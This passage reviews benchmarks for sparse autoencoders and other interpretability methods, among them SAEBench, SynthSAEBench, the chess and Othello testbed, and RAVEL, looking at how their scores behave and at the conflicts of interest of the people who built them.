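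Bartoš and colleagues used simulated data from four earlier papers to build a prototype benchmark for methods that correct for publication bias in meta-analysis. One recent method, p-uniform\*, outperformed its predecessor on data from two of the papers. It behaved erratically on data from the other two, where some simulated sets of studies had few or no non-significant results. Its developers had already noted this weakness, but a comparison that used only the first two papers' data would not have revealed it.

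The prototype also shows which choices remain open. Bartoš is a co-developer of one of the methods, RoBMA, and disclosed this, adding that other researchers had developed all the data-generating processes. But the team added some scores of its own, including the positive likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR}^{+}=\frac{P(\text{significant result}\mid\text{real effect})}{P(\text{significant result}\mid\text{no effect})}.$$

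A method that detects 80% of real effects but also reports an effect in 40% of cases without one has a ratio of only 2 (80% divided by 40%). RoBMA was the only method that did well on this ratio. The ratio is a sensible measure, and anyone can recalculate the results from the public data. But developers who don't control the data can still choose a measure that suits their method.

Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also adjust new methods until they rank highly on a public benchmark. Developers can also change the ranking by contributing data. If the benchmark weights every contributed dataset equally, a developer can gain by adding several similar datasets that favour their method. If it weights every simulated condition equally, they can gain by adding a single favourable dataset with many conditions. Somebody therefore has to decide what the benchmark accepts, and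 Bartoš and colleagues worry that a few maintainers with this power may not be impartial. They suggest hosting the benchmark on a public platform, where maintainers recalculate a random part of each submission and anyone can continue with a copy if the maintainers stop supporting it.

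## Sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello models

Bartoš and colleagues wanted researchers to contribute new methods and new test data separately. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) introduced both in one paper, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They presented a testbed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), two scores, and a training technique, p-annealing, that did well on those scores. Newer SAE designs have since overtaken p-annealing, though several later comparisons have included it, and researchers still use the testbed.

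### The testbed

The testbed uses two language models trained on written records of games. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model from 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. Both learned to predict how a record continues, and neither received a picture or description of the board.

The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces. Researchers can also read the position from either model's activations with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to known positions. A good SAE should therefore find features that correspond to the board.

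Karvonen and colleagues defined yes-or-no properties that a program can check, such as whether a knight is on f3. They defined 768 of these for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello, one for each disc colour on each square. For chess, they added about 140 strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Coverage measures how well single SAE features match single properties. A feature counts as "on" when its strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest recorded value. Suppose 100 positions have a knight on f3, and a feature is on in 80 of these and in 20 others. Its precision (the share of "on" positions that have the knight) is 80%, and so is its recall (the share of knight positions in which it is on). The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.8 here.

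For each property $g$ in the set $G$, coverage takes the best F1 score of any feature $f_i$, then averages these:

$$\text{Coverage}=\max_t\;\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i F_1(f_i,t;\,g).$$

In an example from their slides, Karvonen and colleagues give best F1 scores of 0.99 for a white pawn on b6, 0.83 for a white pawn on b7 and 0.23 for a black queen on h7. If these were the only properties, coverage would be the mean of the three scores, 0.68.

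Board reconstruction measures how much of the position someone could recover from all the features together. In 1,000 games, the team looked for features that indicate a property with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a piece wherever at least one such feature was on, and compared the predicted board $\hat B_t$ with the real board $B$ in every position $x$ of the test set $D$:

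$$\text{Reconstruction}=\max_t\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}F_1\big(\hat B_t(x),B(x)\big).$$

If there are 20 pieces to find and the features predict 16, of which 15 are correct, the F1 score is 0.83. (The paper prints the choice of $t$ inside both averages, but the team's descriptions have one threshold per SAE.)

An SAE can score well on reconstruction and poorly on coverage. A feature that is active only when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 has perfect precision for each piece, but it misses every position with just one of them. Karvonen's blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes a real feature of this kind. When this feature is active, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3, and when its activation is above half its maximum, there is also a 98% chance of a black bishop on g4.

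### How p-annealing works

Developers want an SAE to use few features at a time. They can't train it directly on the number of active features, because that number changes in jumps, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. Standard SAEs therefore penalise the sum of the features' strengths. This causes shrinkage, where the SAE makes its features weaker than they should be because that lowers the penalty.

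P-annealing raises each strength to a power $p$ that changes with the training step $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2+\lambda_s\sum_i f_i(a)^{p_s}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty regardless of its strength, so the penalty approaches a count of the active features. For example, when $p=1$, one feature of strength 4 gives a penalty of 4, the same as four features of strength 1. When $p=0.2$, the strong feature gives a penalty of only about 1.3, while the four weak ones still give 4.

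Training that starts with a low $p$ tends to get stuck in poor solutions. The team therefore kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2. Because a change in $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, they adjusted its weight at each step, using the strengths from recent batches of data:

$$\lambda_{s+1}=\lambda_s\,\frac{\sum f^{\,p_s}}{\sum f^{\,p_{s+1}}}.$$

### A clear win and a near tie

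Karvonen and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE: standard and gated, each with and without p-annealing. A gated SAE, a design from Google DeepMind, calculates separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, which takes 50% more computation each time it runs. The researchers trained over 500 SAEs for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 features and many penalty weights.

| Game and score | Best SAE on an untrained model | Best SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
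|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAE scores are the best from any of the four kinds of SAE. An appendix gives lower best scores for the same chess properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. The paper shows each kind's results only in scatterplots, so readers can see roughly how the kinds rank but not exactly how far p-annealing leads.

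P-annealing consistently beat the standard SAE on coverage and on older measures. The paper describes p-annealing and the gated SAE as "on par" and their coverage as comparable, but also reports "clear improvements" from p-annealing on the new scores. In Karvonen's post, p-annealing typically performs best.

In chess, gated SAEs did better than p-annealed ones on loss recovered, an older measure of how well the language model still predicts the game when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. P-annealing beat the standard SAE outright, but any lead over the gated SAE appeared only on the scores the team had designed.

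### Who designed the scores and who proposed the method

According to the paper's contribution statement, Karvonen, Marks, Rager, Brinkmann and Smith designed the scores. Wright ran the first experiments with $p$ below 1, then proposed p-annealing together with Mayrink Verdun and Marks. Marks therefore worked on both the scores and the method. Rager and Brinkmann helped design the scores and program the training methods.

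This division of labour is looser than in the blind plant methylation study, because everyone involved was an author of the same paper and had an interest in its success. But Wright, who led the work on the method, did not design the scores. Karvonen helped design them but did not propose the method.

### Choices that could have helped p-annealing

The most questionable choice was which methods to compare against. The paper cites OpenAI's TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features, but does not test it. In June 2024, before the paper appeared, Anthropic researchers reported in Transformer Circuits that TopK and gated SAEs performed similarly and that both were better than standard ones. Karvonen later added TopK to the plots in the blog post and noted that the paper had left it out. The team also used the original recipe for the standard SAE, although Anthropic had published an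 improved one in April 2024.

Tuning may have helped too. The team describes trying a fixed low $p$ and a constant penalty weight, and fixing the problems that each caused. The paper describes no comparable work on the gated SAE beyond varying the penalty.

The scores may also suit p-annealing. With $p=0.2$, the penalty on a feature of strength 0.1 is 63% of the penalty on one of strength 1, which strongly pushes training to switch weak features off completely. That should help precision, on which both scores depend. This would be a real merit, though loss recovered might not reflect it. The effect is probably limited, because the team also tried thresholds that ignore weak activity. Karvonen calls the 95% cut-off for precision arbitrary, but it has no obvious connection to p-annealing.

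### Protection from the rules of the game

The rules of chess determine whether there is a knight on f3, so the team could not adjust the right answers to suit p-annealing the way developers can when they build their own simulator. The Othello model came from other researchers, and Karvonen had published the chess model earlier.

The team made the test harder for every SAE by leaving out chess pieces still on their starting squares, because an SAE can predict these from how far the game has progressed. An SAE trained on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

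The strategic properties are a less reliable test of SAEs, because the team chose them using its own knowledge of chess. For squares under threat, the best SAE had a coverage of 0.71 on the trained model and 0.60 on an untrained one, so much of that score does not depend on anything the model learned. Linear probes scored only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, so the model may not represent these properties in a form that an SAE could find.

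Even for single pieces, the ground truth describes the board, not the model's features. The model might store common groups of pieces as one feature, and a faithful SAE would then get a low coverage score. Karvonen acknowledges that nobody knows the highest achievable coverage. This uncertainty applies to all four kinds of SAE, but it could still affect their ranking if one kind tends to split such groups and another keeps them together.

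The team released its code, data and SAEs, so others could check the results or reuse the test. For instance, *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) used the chess properties and coverage to judge another group's new method.

### Later comparisons

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Karvonen co-wrote, returned to the chess model. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested sets of features, so that a small set of general features has to work without the more specific ones. The best scores of standard, p-annealed, gated, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs were "fairly comparable" on both coverage and reconstruction. P-annealing had lost most of its advantage on its own testbed, at least at each design's best settings. The developers of the Matryoshka SAE had some reason to play down differences on a test where their design did not stand out, but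 they had no obvious reason to favour gated SAEs over p-annealing.

In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested seven kinds of SAE on ordinary language models with eight measures. When SAEs used fewer than 100 features at a time, p-annealing beat only the standard SAE on loss recovered. It consistently beat the gated SAE on absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to switch on because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. For example, a feature for words starting with S might stay off for "short". In a March 2025 update to the blog post that introduced SAEBench, the team wrote that p-annealed, gated, TopK and two similar kinds were often hard to tell apart.

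This comparison was not independent, since Karvonen and Rager trained the SAEs and Marks helped supervise the project. However, any bias towards p-annealing, their earlier method, should have raised its rank. Inexperience is also unlikely to explain the low rank, because the people running p-annealing had helped develop or test it.

None of p-annealing's developers took part in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which used the Othello model to detect illegal moves. After an illegal move, the model's activations change less than usual from one move to the next. The paper measured these changes in the original activations and in the features of eight kinds of SAE. The original activations gave an AUC of 0.68. The gated SAE did best, at about 0.75, ahead of p-annealing with or without gating.

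Hindupur and Ba had helped develop one of the other SAEs in the test, and the team introduced a variant of it, but neither of these designs won. The team therefore had no evident stake in whether gated or p-annealed SAEs ranked higher. But it took both from the collection Karvonen and colleagues had released, and it used measures from the board-game testbed, including coverage and reconstruction, to set the sparsity at which it compared the designs. It also tested only one SAE of each kind, so the gated SAE's lead could partly be luck.

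Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that sparser ones tend to concentrate their activity in a few dominant features, which were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. Moving the penalty closer to a count of active features, as p-annealing does, may therefore not produce more meaningful features.

Results on language models have supported the claim that p-annealing improves on standard SAEs. In SAEBench, p-annealing beat the standard SAE on loss recovered, absorption and three other measures, even though the standard SAE now used Anthropic's improved recipe. It is still fair to describe p-annealing's mixed results against gated SAEs as parity, but no later comparison confirmed that it was generally better. The 2024 paper had already reported that gated SAEs could do better on loss recovered, so the later results mainly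 weaken its more favourable interpretation of the new scores.

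## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks and the audit of 2026

P-annealing showed no general advantage over gated SAEs on SAEBench, which has become the standard test for new SAE designs. Several of SAEBench's 15 authors also develop SAEs or build other tests for them. Two of them, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, helped develop the Matryoshka SAE and published it with Bart Bussmann and Noa Nabeshima in March 2025, the same month as SAEBench. Another, David Chanin, built an artificial testbed called SynthSAEBench with Adrià Garriga-Alonso in February 2026. Three months later, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to audit SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

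### The nested loss and SAEBench

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its features in a fixed order. It has to reconstruct each activation several times, first from a short stretch at the start of the list and then from longer and longer stretches. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big(\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert_2^2+\lambda S_m\Big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

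Here $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone, $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on those features, and the last term helps keep features from going unused. If the stretches contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 features, the first 128 are used in all four reconstructions and the last 2,048 in only one.

This discourages absorption. Suppose an activation contains "dog" and "golden retriever" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An ordinary SAE can use one fewer active feature by learning a single direction that combines the two and leaving its dog feature off for retrievers. In a Matryoshka SAE with "dog" among the first 128 features and "golden retriever" later in the list, the shortest reconstruction can use only the dog feature. Its squared error is 1 with that feature on and 2 with it off, so training tends to keep it on. The reconstruction from the full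 list is worse as a result.

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench because most earlier work had judged SAEs by measures whose practical relevance was unclear. They also released a large collection of trained SAEs so that others could compare designs without training SAEs themselves. Zhang and Wang used 252 of these, covering seven designs, three sizes and two language models.

According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka SAEs did unusually well on SAEBench for a design that reconstructs activations poorly. These SAEs did well at sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from only a few SAE features.

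Two of the four Matryoshka developers had helped build the benchmark on which their method did well. SAEBench also includes a score for absorption, the fault that Matryoshka's nested loss is meant to reduce. A method that fixes a known fault should do well on a test for it, so this is not in itself evidence of bias. But Matryoshka's overall standing depends on how much weight a user gives such scores relative to reconstruction. Its developers also reported that their SAEs were only about level with other designs on the chess testbed.

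### 16,384 planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench partly because SAEBench's scores were noisy. They planted 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space and tried to copy some of the complications of real models.

To produce one activation, the program draws a number $g_i$ for each feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between features. Feature $i$ is present if

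$$g_i>\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ sets how often the feature occurs. The threshold is 0.25 for the most common features ($p_i = 0.4$) and 3.29 for the rarest ($p_i = 0.0005$).

The program then applies a hierarchy. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, with 128 features at the top level, 512 at the second, 2,048 at the third and 8,192 at the bottom. A feature can be present only if its parent is, and at most one of four siblings can be present at a time, as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Finally, the program gives each present feature a strength $c_i$, typically between 4 and 5, and adds up the directions:

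$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b.$$

An average activation contains 34 features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 features. Besides standard and Matryoshka SAEs, they tested three other designs:

- BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can have more active features than others.
- JumpReLU switches a feature on only when its strength exceeds a learned threshold.
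- Matching Pursuit picks features one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is still missing from the reconstruction.

Among the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 at their best setting. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but were poor at finding the features. Supervised probes, which are classifiers trained on the right answers, reached 0.974. That comparison somewhat favours the probes, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the cut-off that maximised F1 for each probe but counted an SAE feature as present whenever its strength was above zero.

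Neither of them had developed the Matryoshka SAE, but parts of their design suited it. The nested loss exploits structure like the planted trees, and Bussmann and colleagues had used a small hierarchical set-up of their own when they introduced the method. The nested stretches contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 features, and the top three levels of the trees had the first three of these sizes. This may be a coincidence, since all four numbers are powers of two, but nobody could match the stretches to a real model's hierarchy, because it is unknown.

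Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also wrote a new auxiliary term for the Matryoshka SAE, which improved its results, especially when few features were active. They gave JumpReLU special care too, by adjusting its settings to the synthetic data.

Matryoshka kept its lead when they varied the features' correlations and frequencies and used deeper trees whose levels matched the stretches less closely. They did not report a version without trees, which would have shown how much of the lead depends on hierarchy.

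### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso listed five findings from language models that SynthSAEBench reproduces, and concluded that performance on it transfers to real SAEs:

- Matryoshka SAEs find good features despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.
- SAE features are worse classifiers than supervised probes.
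- When SAEs use more features at a time, recall rises and precision falls.

The last two findings would probably appear on almost any testbed, because supervised probes, unlike SAEs, learn from the right answers, and a detector that goes off more often usually catches more true cases and gives more false alarms. The other three are better evidence because they concern the ranking of the designs. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew all five findings when they published the benchmark, and a testbed that reproduces known results can still be wrong about the next design.

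They conceded that they did not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy or the amount of overlap, because nobody knows these values for a real model. Real networks may also represent some concepts in ways other than single directions, or have properties that nobody has thought to simulate. They therefore recommended SynthSAEBench as a first check before tests on language models, arguing that an SAE that fails when its basic assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model.

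At least one of the unknown settings affects the ranking. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more from one activation to the next, the standard SAE matched the planted directions better than any other design, including Matryoshka, and they could not explain why.

### A toy test with a different winner

Also in February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with random directions and no correlations or hierarchy. Each activation contained 20 features on average. In one version all features were equally common, and in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000.

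They tested Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, each with 3,200 features, of which an average of 20 were active, the correct number. Later they ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, with 20 or 100 active features. The last two columns of the table give the average similarity between planted features and the closest learned directions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| SAE design | Toy test, equal frequencies: features recovered | Toy test, unequal frequencies: features recovered | SynthSAEBench, 20 active | SynthSAEBench, 100 active |
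|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.309 | 0.375 |

In the version with equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonable. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reached the same conclusion from Matching Pursuit, although the two teams' rankings differ.

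The toy test is harder partly because its features are more crowded. If $K$ features of strength 1 are present and their directions are random in $D$ dimensions, a reading along the direction of an absent feature has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{K/D}.$$

The formula gives 0.45 for the toy test and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench, relative to the strength of a typical feature. An SAE therefore has more trouble telling present features from absent ones in the toy test. A layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, has 2,304 dimensions. If it held 100 features at a time, the formula would also give 0.21, but nobody knows how many it actually holds.

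The lack of hierarchy also matters for Matryoshka. When all features are independent and equally common, the first stretch has no general features to learn, so the nested loss may push the SAE to blend unrelated features there. This cannot explain why BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed, because they have no nested loss.

The two tests also measure success differently. Korznikov and colleagues counted how many of the planted features an SAE had found. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only a quarter as many features as they had planted and scored only the features that the SAE had learned, so missing the rare ones did not lower the score. In the toy test with unequal frequencies, the SAEs found almost only the most common features. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all occurrences, which helps explain how an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct fairly well.

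### The same testbed in other hands

Both teams in the last two columns of the table used SynthSAEBench, so differences in the data cannot explain their results. Matryoshka ranked first when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran the benchmark and last when Korznikov and colleagues did. TopK, which ranked first for Korznikov and colleagues, was not among the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested.

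The most likely explanation is that the two teams trained their SAEs differently. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their toy test, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adapted theirs to SynthSAEBench and given Matryoshka its new auxiliary term. Korznikov and colleagues' result could therefore reflect less skill with the method, as in the cross-design experiment on PINSPlus and SFMEB. The teams also used different measures of similarity, and Korznikov and colleagues did not state how many features their SAEs had on this testbed. Without runs that change one of these factors at a time, it is unclear which result a typical user should expect.

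Korznikov and colleagues are not complete outsiders either, since some of them had introduced a competing design, OrtSAE, in 2025, though they left it out of these tests. They had no evident reason to favour TopK and played down its success. They called its lead an artefact of the simplified set-up because, on real language-model activations, TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen components did about as well as fully trained ones. This explanation is less convincing because TopK also led in their own run on SynthSAEBench, where the data had correlations and a hierarchy.

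### Claude tunes an SAE

A stronger test of SynthSAEBench is whether improvements made on it carry over to language models. In a 2026 blog post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin described leaving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to improve an SAE overnight. Claude repeatedly came up with a change, coded it, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote up the result. By morning, the F1 score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day and some suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, about the same as the supervised probes.

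Two of the five successful changes were Claude's own ideas, and the others came from Chanin's code or suggestions. The most original change used LISTA, an algorithm from a 2010 paper. After selecting features in the usual way, the SAE subtracts its reconstruction from the input and runs the remainder through the encoder. It then adds 30% of the result to its first estimates and selects features again. Using more than three rounds improved the reconstruction but made the features worse.

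A commenter, apparently Bussmann, had run Claude agents on the same task and got an F1 score of 0.989 with a different idea. For each active feature $j$, this version calculates

$$s_j=(a-\hat a)\cdot w_j+f_j\lVert w_j\rVert^2,$$

which measures how much of the activation remains along direction $w_j$ after subtracting all the other features. If little remains, the SAE switches feature $j$ off. This removed about a third of the active features. A supervised probe reads each feature separately and cannot subtract the others, which may be why this SAE could beat a score that Chanin had described as a ceiling.

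Scores on SynthSAEBench hardly vary between training runs, so these gains are too large to be luck. But they could come from fitting the SAE to one set of artificial data, and Chanin suspected that some did. On language models, the LISTA version seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on SynthSAEBench. With a smaller correction, Chanin could not distinguish any improvement from noise. The commenter had not tried the other version on SAEBench. When Chanin wrote, no gain from either experiment had been shown to carry over to language models, though Chanin thought at least one of the smaller changes almost certainly would.

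*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) gives AI agents a similar task but avoids the problem of transfer by having them improve SAEs on real activations. The agents start from SAEBench, and their results must hold for two families of language models. However, the main goal is better reconstruction for a given sparsity. Agents could reach it with a design like Matching Pursuit, which reconstructed well on SynthSAEBench without finding the planted features.

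### Repeating SAEBench's scores

Chanin estimated that properly testing a single design change on SAEBench could easily cost over $1,000, because the scores are so noisy. The scores also conflicted, so that TPP, for example, might rise while SCR fell.

SCR, or spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on misleading data, such as biographies in which one profession always goes with one gender. The tester removes the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measures how much this improves the classifier on balanced data. TPP, or targeted probe perturbation, uses a classifier for each of several professions. The tester removes the features that matter most for one profession and checks whether only that profession's classifier gets worse. For both scores, the tester chooses how many features to remove, and a "top-50" score is the result of removing 50.

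In the audit, Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The SAE never changed, so any difference between runs came from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, two SAEs tested once each need to differ by at least

$$t_{0.025,4}\;s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The factor $\sqrt2$ is there because both scores contain noise, and $t_{0.025,4}=2.78$ allows for estimating $s$ from only five runs.

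| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.008 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.035 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
| TPP top-50 | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% |
| TPP top-500 | 0.039 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% |
| SCR top-10 | 0.031 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
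| SCR top-500 | 0.086 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |

The 23% for TPP top-50 is high partly because its mean score is low. SCR top-500 is just as noisy in absolute terms. On three other SAEs, the percentage for TPP top-50 ranged from 6% to 18%. Even so, a researcher who tests two SAEs once each with TPP top-50 would need a difference almost as large as the score itself to tell them apart.

The first row is sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that the maintainers added after SAEBench came out. Chanin found it the most reliable score and attributed this to its many datasets and more careful training of the classifiers.

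### Scores during training

Chanin then tested four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, at intervals during training. Scores on a good benchmark should rise as an SAE learns. TPP and SCR both fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more features. At the usual setting of ten features, TPP rose, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

Chanin took the falling scores to imply the absurd conclusion that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That goes a little too far, because the analysis left out untrained SAEs and the first 100 million tokens of training. The argument also assumes that more training produces better features. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and both SynthSAEBench and the toy test had shown that SAEs can reconstruct well without finding the right features. The scores could therefore have fallen because the features got worse. But SCR and TPP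 also ranked the SAEs differently depending on how many features the tester removed, which is harder to defend.

For a more demanding test, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested stretches they used at each training step. Chanin trained each version three times, with different seeds, and tested each SAE at nine points. The variance of a score then has three parts: differences between versions, between seeds and between points in training. The useful part is

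$$\text{share}=\frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}}+V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{point}}}.$$

Only seven of 34 scores had a share above 0.20, a level that pure noise would exceed less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the fraction of features in use, and two of these four (mean squared error and explained variance) carry nearly the same information. The other three were two settings of sae-probes and one score from RAVEL, which tests whether editing features changes one fact without changing others.

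The remaining 27 scores did not necessarily fail, because nobody knows whether the four versions differ in feature quality. If they are equally good, an accurate score should show no difference. The versions did differ consistently in reconstruction error, but that is a different property. The result is still a useful warning to developers, who often compare variants about as similar as these. For nine of the scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. If winners were random, this would happen for about 13 of 34 independent scores, so Chanin treated it only as an illustration.

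### Checking the scores against planted features

For the third part, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Because the features were planted, Chanin could measure how good each SAE was and check whether the scores ranked the SAEs correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means they are reversed and 0 means they are unrelated.

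On tasks about features the SAEs could be expected to learn, scores for sparse probing with 16 features had correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 with how closely the SAEs matched the planted directions. For TPP top-10, the correlation was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 at top-10 but −0.64 at top-500, where SAEs that matched the directions more closely tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE with the true directions and strengths, and it scored lower on SCR top-10 than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

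A likely reason is that a perfect SAE stores the unwanted attribute in just one or two features, so removing ten also takes out at least eight harmless ones. A worse SAE spreads the attribute over more features, so removing ten or even 500 does less harm. If so, the fault lies in removing a fixed number of features, and SCR might work better if testers adjusted that number for each SAE.

Chanin repeated the check on three variants of SynthSAEBench. The correlation for SCR top-10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, which Chanin considered too wide for noise in the tasks to explain. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and with five, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5. This range is therefore weak evidence that the score behaves differently on different data.

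Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that the other scores were noisier and worse at distinguishing between SAEs than the field had assumed.

### Insider criticism and a home-made yardstick

Researchers rarely publish evidence that their own benchmark works badly, which makes the audit somewhat more credible. Chanin also released the code and the trained SAEs, and checked that the test runs reproduced SAEBench's published scores for one SAE.

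However, Chanin was mainly criticising colleagues' contributions. SCR and TPP grew out of work by Samuel Marks, Can Rager and others, and Marks and Rager are both SAEBench authors. The absorption score came from a paper that Chanin led. Chanin left it out of the audit because absorption is a specific fault and does not measure overall quality. This is sensible, but it means the score closest to Chanin's own work went untested.

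Chanin also stood to gain from a negative result, because the case for the newer SynthSAEBench rests partly on the noise in SAEBench. The reasoning is also circular, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had supported SynthSAEBench by pointing out that it agreed with results from SAEBench, and Chanin then used it to judge SAEBench's scores. This circularity is less serious than it sounds, because the agreement mainly concerned sparse probing, which passed the audit.

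The first two parts of the audit used real language models, not SynthSAEBench, so the noise in TPP and the falling SCR scores would be reasons for caution even if the artificial data were unrealistic. The claims that SCR can reverse the true order and that sparse probing tracks it do depend on SynthSAEBench. The sparse probing claim may matter more, since it supports a recommendation about what to use.

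Two results from language models suggest limits to that recommendation. Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE, so that each feature kept its activation strengths but had another feature's direction. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86, because it uses only the activation strengths. SCR fell from 0.21 to zero, and TPP also dropped, so the two scores that Chanin advised against can detect a fault that sparse probing cannot. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random, frozen directions scored 0.69 on single-feature probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. The trained SAE was significantly better at this task in only 21 of their 30 comparisons with frozen SAEs.

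## RAVEL and AxBench: benchmarks published with a competing method

SAEBench and SynthSAEBench mainly compare SAEs with one another. RAVEL and AxBench also compare SAEs with methods that learn from labelled examples. A group centred on Stanford University published RAVEL in February 2024 and AxBench in January 2025, and introduced a method of its own with each. Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts and Atticus Geiger worked on both. The benchmarks use real language models, so the group could not build in known right answers. It scored methods mainly by how editing a model's activations changes its output.

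### Moving Paris to Asia

RAVEL covers five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It lists the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude of each of its 3,552 cities. When a language model processes "Paris", a single activation can hold several of these facts. The task is to find the part of the activation that holds one of these facts and none of the others.

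In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) checked each proposed part of an activation by swapping it between prompts. For example, they ran Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on "Paris is in the continent of" and "Tokyo is a large city", then replaced the part of the Paris activation that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part of the Tokyo activation. If the method has found the right part, the model should answer "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

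The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute to the other entity's value. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. The main score is the mean of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac12\,(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso}).$$

Copying the whole activation tends to change the continent but also the language. An edit with no effect leaves both unchanged. If the model answers every prompt correctly before the edit, such an edit gets about 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, so its main score is about 50%. A method therefore needs to score well above 50% to show that it has separated anything.

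### Training on what the test measures

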